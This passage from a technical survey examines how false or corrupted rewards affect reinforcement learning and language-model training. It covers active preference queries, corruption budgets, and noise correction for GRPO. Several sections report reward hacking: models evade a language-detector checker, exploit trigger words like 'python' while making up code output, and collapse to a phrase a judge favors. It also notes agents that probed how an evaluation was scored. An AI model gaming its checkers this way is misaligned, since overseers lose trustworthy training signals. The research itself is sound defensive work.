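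The agent of Plaut and colleagues doesn't use rewards, so false rewards can't mislead it. It asks a mentor about actions instead, and must trust the mentor completely.

An agent can't get the same protection by pursuing a possibly false reward while staying close to a learned imitation of the mentor. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a KL penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent if the penalty keeps the agent close to a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted policy would do. The pessimistic agent also learns a model of its mentor, but uses it only to decide when to ask the mentor.

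## Do these guarantees carry over to the training of language models?

Developers train language models on rewards from several sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers often train a reward model to predict these choices, then use it to score the many responses that people don't have time to read. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can compare a final answer with a reference or run a program on tests.

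*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes RLHF as querying an oracle, with few queries because of the cost of human labels. Each query is a response, or a pair of responses, for the oracle to judge. The oracle can be a person, a reward model or a checker. Its feedback is corrupted when, for example, people prefer confident mistakes or tests pass broken programs.

One difference is that a language model usually doesn't choose when to query the oracle. The training pipeline selects which responses the oracle judges. But the model still affects what the oracle judges, because it writes those responses.

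### Which comparisons are worth buying?

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) treats each prompt as a context and each response as an arm in a contextual bandit. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the larger the difference in reward between two responses, the more likely a person is to prefer the better one. In each round, the algorithm compares a promising response with a randomly drawn one. It requests a human judgment only if its uncertainty about the difference in their rewards exceeds a threshold.

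Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is of order d²/Δ and the number of queries is of order d²/Δ², where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest gap across all prompts. With ten features and a gap of 0.1, these formulas give a regret of 1,000 and 10,000 queries, however long the run. But the designers have to know Δ, and if it is 0.001, the formula gives 100 million queries.

Ji and colleagues also built a practical version, which their theorem doesn't cover. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If the model predicts with at least 82 percent confidence which response a person would prefer, it is trained on that prediction. Otherwise it is trained on the human label. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model with about 62,000 comparisons, and averaged the scores on six benchmarks.

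| Training | Human labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO on all comparisons | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| The same run, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Active queries plus the model's own guesses | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| Active queries only | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |

Active querying matched the full dataset with about half the labels, but stopping early did too, to within 0.06 points. Without the model's own guesses, choosing which comparisons to query gave no advantage. The active version's lead also came entirely from TruthfulQA. On the other five benchmarks, it averaged slightly below ordinary DPO.

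Later evidence is also mixed. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared active and random selection while models with up to 7 billion parameters generated new responses during training. Their method picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then the pairs of responses whose estimated rewards differ most. It had no consistent advantage over random selection and took about 20 times as long per round of queries. They suggest that a model's fresh responses are varied enough to learn from without active selection. However, they tested only one selection method, and it selects pairs with large reward differences, whereas the rule of Ji and colleagues selects pairs with small ones.

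Active selection did help in one case where training was unstable. With the small model Gemma-2B and a weak judge, random selection lowered general benchmark scores by 12 points on average because some runs collapsed, while active selection lowered them by 0.4 points. But in other runs with this judge, models won more than 90 percent of comparisons even though their benchmark scores fell by more than 10 points, and choosing different pairs did not reliably prevent this.

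Better selection rules may still exist. Many methods choose the questions that most reduce overall uncertainty about the reward function. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this goal doesn't suit preference learning. They prove a bound on the number of labels needed, which depends on how hard the particular problem is, and their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real and synthetic data.

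### Which judge should answer?

If judges differ, the pipeline can also choose whom to ask. In *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023), an agent repeatedly decides whether to act or to ask one of several teachers. On a task of recommending conferences, an agent that chose its teacher earned consistently more than one given a random teacher, which typically failed to find the best option. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses the conversation and the teacher together, since a person may judge some topics better than others.

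The most accurate teacher isn't always the most informative. If teachers make fewer mistakes when the difference between two responses is large, how often they make mistakes reveals the size of the difference. In the usual model, a teacher who prefers A to B 73 percent of the time reveals that A's reward is higher by 1. A teacher who always picks the better response reveals only which one is better. The agent needs the size of the difference to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss. Designers can infer that size from a teacher's choices only if they know how error-prone the teacher is.

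### How many responses must a checker see?

An automatic checker can often judge every response, but a model may need very many attempts to solve a hard problem. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) calculated how many reward queries policy-gradient training needs when it starts from a base model. In their simplified setting, each prompt has one correct response, a sequence of N tokens (pieces of text) with k options for each. The model's token scores are linear in fixed features, and a margin γ separates the correct token from the others.

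Their method uses most of its queries where the model fails. The current model answers first. If the checker rejects the answer, the pipeline draws more, half of them from the base model and half at random, until one is correct or it reaches a limit. If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, reducing the error to ε takes on the order of

(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²

queries, up to logarithms. With α and ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.1, this is 20,000. They proved that no method can do much better in the worst case.

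If the base model does no better than chance on a prompt, α is 1/k^N. For 20 tokens (N = 20) with ten options each (k = 10), that is 1 in 10²⁰, so the formula gives about 10²² queries. The pipeline needs far fewer queries if the checker can also judge unfinished responses, a design called process rewards, because it can then find the correct tokens one at a time. The formula becomes (N·k + 1/ε)/γ², which gives 30,000 queries.

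In a small simulation, the base model had almost no chance of answering 4 of 32 kinds of prompt correctly. Training on final answers did not improve any of the four, while process rewards did. All these results assume the checker is always right.

### When some preferences are false

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, apply the idea of a corruption budget to comparisons. An adversary sees both responses and the true preference, and can reverse at most C answers. The regret is of order

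d·√T + d·C

and they proved that this is nearly the best possible. With ten features and a million rounds, 1,000 reversed answers raise it from about 10,000 to 20,000.

The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it is very uncertain about, because a false label does the most harm where there is little other evidence. This conflicts with the rule for using fewer labels, which selects those same comparisons. A pipeline that requests only the most informative labels therefore makes each false label more damaging.

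The formula omits a factor that can be large. If the rewards of two responses differ by 5, people prefer the better one 99.3 percent of the time, and that percentage hardly rises as the difference grows. Allowing for differences this large multiplies the bound by about 150. Di and colleagues removed this factor from the first term but not from the term with C.

Developers often train on a fixed dataset instead. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker can inspect such a dataset and alter a share ε of the comparisons. Their method alternates between dropping the share ε of comparisons that the reward function explains worst and refitting the function to the rest. It then looks for a policy that does well under every reward function still consistent with the data.

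How much reward the policy loses depends on what the dataset covers. If the comparisons are informative about every feature, the loss grows roughly in proportion to ε, the corrupted share of the data. Under two weaker assumptions, it grows as √ε or ε^(1/4). For 1 percent corruption, these terms are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, before factors that increase with the number of features and the length of the task. Collecting more data doesn't reduce these terms if ε stays the same.

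Dropping the worst-fitting comparisons also can't correct a bias that most annotators share. If most of them favor long answers, the worst-fitting comparisons may come from those who don't.

### When a checker makes random mistakes

A checker can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Suppose both happen at random, with fixed probabilities. The average observed reward is then 1 minus the false-negative rate for a correct answer, and the false-positive rate for a wrong one. The difference is

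J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares each response with the average for the same prompt, so the checker's errors matter only through J, the rate at which it accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that if J is above zero, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. If J is zero, the model drifts in no consistent direction, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. In the paper's experiments with a model that writes Python programs, training also switched from helping to harming at J = 0.

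El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that random errors also lower the final accuracy if training includes a fixed penalty for departing from the original model. The weaker reward signal then loses more ground to the penalty. Their correction replaces each observed reward r by

(r − false-positive rate)/J

If 10 percent of wrong answers are accepted and 20 percent of correct ones are rejected, an accepted answer counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14. The average reward is then 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

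They estimated the error rates of real reward models on labeled examples, half of which they had spoiled, for instance by changing numbers. The table gives results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

| Task and reward model | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 22% | 32% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Math, AceMath-7B-RM | 2% | 39% | 52.5% | 59.2% |
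| Code, RM-Mistral-7B | 53% | 23% | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The first two rows don't fit the theory well. AceMath has the higher J, 0.59 compared with 0.46, yet training with it gave worse results both before and after correction, so the two error rates evidently don't capture everything that matters about a reward model. The version of the correction used for these results also can't change which responses the reward model favors. Comparing responses within a group cancels the subtraction, so the correction only multiplies every update by 1/J.

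### When training finds the mistakes

Suppose a model answers correctly 0.1 percent of the time, and a checker accepts all correct answers and 1 percent of wrong ones. In each round, the model learns to reproduce the answers that the checker accepted. J starts at 0.99 whether the checker accepts wrong answers at random or always accepts the same ones, but training leads to very different results in the two cases.

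| Checker's errors | Correct at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.1% | 9% | 91% | 99.9% |
| Always the same wrong answers | 0.1% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

A wrong answer that passes once will probably fail next time if the checker's errors are random, but it will pass every time if they are systematic. In the systematic case, after one round the checker accepts everything the model writes, and J is zero.

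In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding errors to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. They trained the models Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives | Mostly slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Much slower learning |
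| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

When the checker falsely rejected answers in English, Qwen learned to avoid rejection by answering in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by repeating English words.

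The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behavior. Responses with "Certainly" mostly still contained correct reasoning, but with "python" the model wrote code and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues found that a trigger was most harmful if it was common at the start of training and came with worse answers than average. Rare triggers that came with worse answers tended to disappear.

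A checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer mistakes at first but led to worse final results.

Similar failures happen with real checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies. In one, a language model served as the judge, and 94 percent of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the judge approved empty answers. Some systematic errors do less harm. Incomplete tests for one set of programming problems raised the training reward but left accuracy on new problems unchanged.

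Gupta and Joshi report that a correction for random noise failed when wrong reference answers were taken from the model's own mistakes, even when the correction used the true error rates. They found no test of such corrections against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

Another approach uses fewer of the checker's verdicts. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) compared a method based on statistical certificates with noise correction under five patterns of error. The certificate method was about 2 points more accurate but covered only about 40 percent of cases, compared with 80 to 87 percent for noise correction. The patterns included errors shared by two checkers, but not a trigger that the model could discover.

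### Which assumptions survive?

The assumption that only a few states are corrupt may hold when training starts. If a trigger appears in 1 percent of the base model's responses, it would appear in at most 10 percent of the responses of a quantilizing agent that makes no response more than ten times as common as in the base model. Ordinary training has no such limit, and in the experiment with near misses, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50.

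Some shifts in reward don't depend on which response is queried. For example, if a judge overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, the error cancels out when GRPO compares them. A trigger word raises the rating of only the response that contains it, so its effect doesn't cancel. Decoupled approval wouldn't solve this, because the trigger is part of the response being judged, and MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step.

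Designers can't fix a corruption budget before training if the model can learn to exploit a loophole in the reward, because the total corruption C then depends on what the model learns. Egashira and colleagues trained for 500 steps with 256 responses each, so a model that triggered a false reward with every response would add 256 to C at each step.

A perfect checker is most plausible for formal proofs, where software verifies every step. But as Gupta and Joshi note, this software checks a proof only against the statement as written, which may not express the intended problem. Checkers based on language models can become less reliable as the model they judge improves. In one study, such a checker rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's.

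Capable agents may also deliberately study how they are scored. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (August 2026) examined agents that misbehaved during an evaluation. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

Trusted checks can help even if they are too expensive to use at every step. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker at every tenth step, models that had stopped improving too early mostly recovered. To prevent the collapse seen with "python", they had to use the perfect checker at every second step, and in most cases the models kept using the trigger. Secure-ETC, the bandit algorithm described earlier, avoids this problem by learning only from checked rewards. A language-model pipeline could do the same by skipping updates from the faulty checker, but with one trusted step in ten,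 it would discard 90 percent of its feedback.
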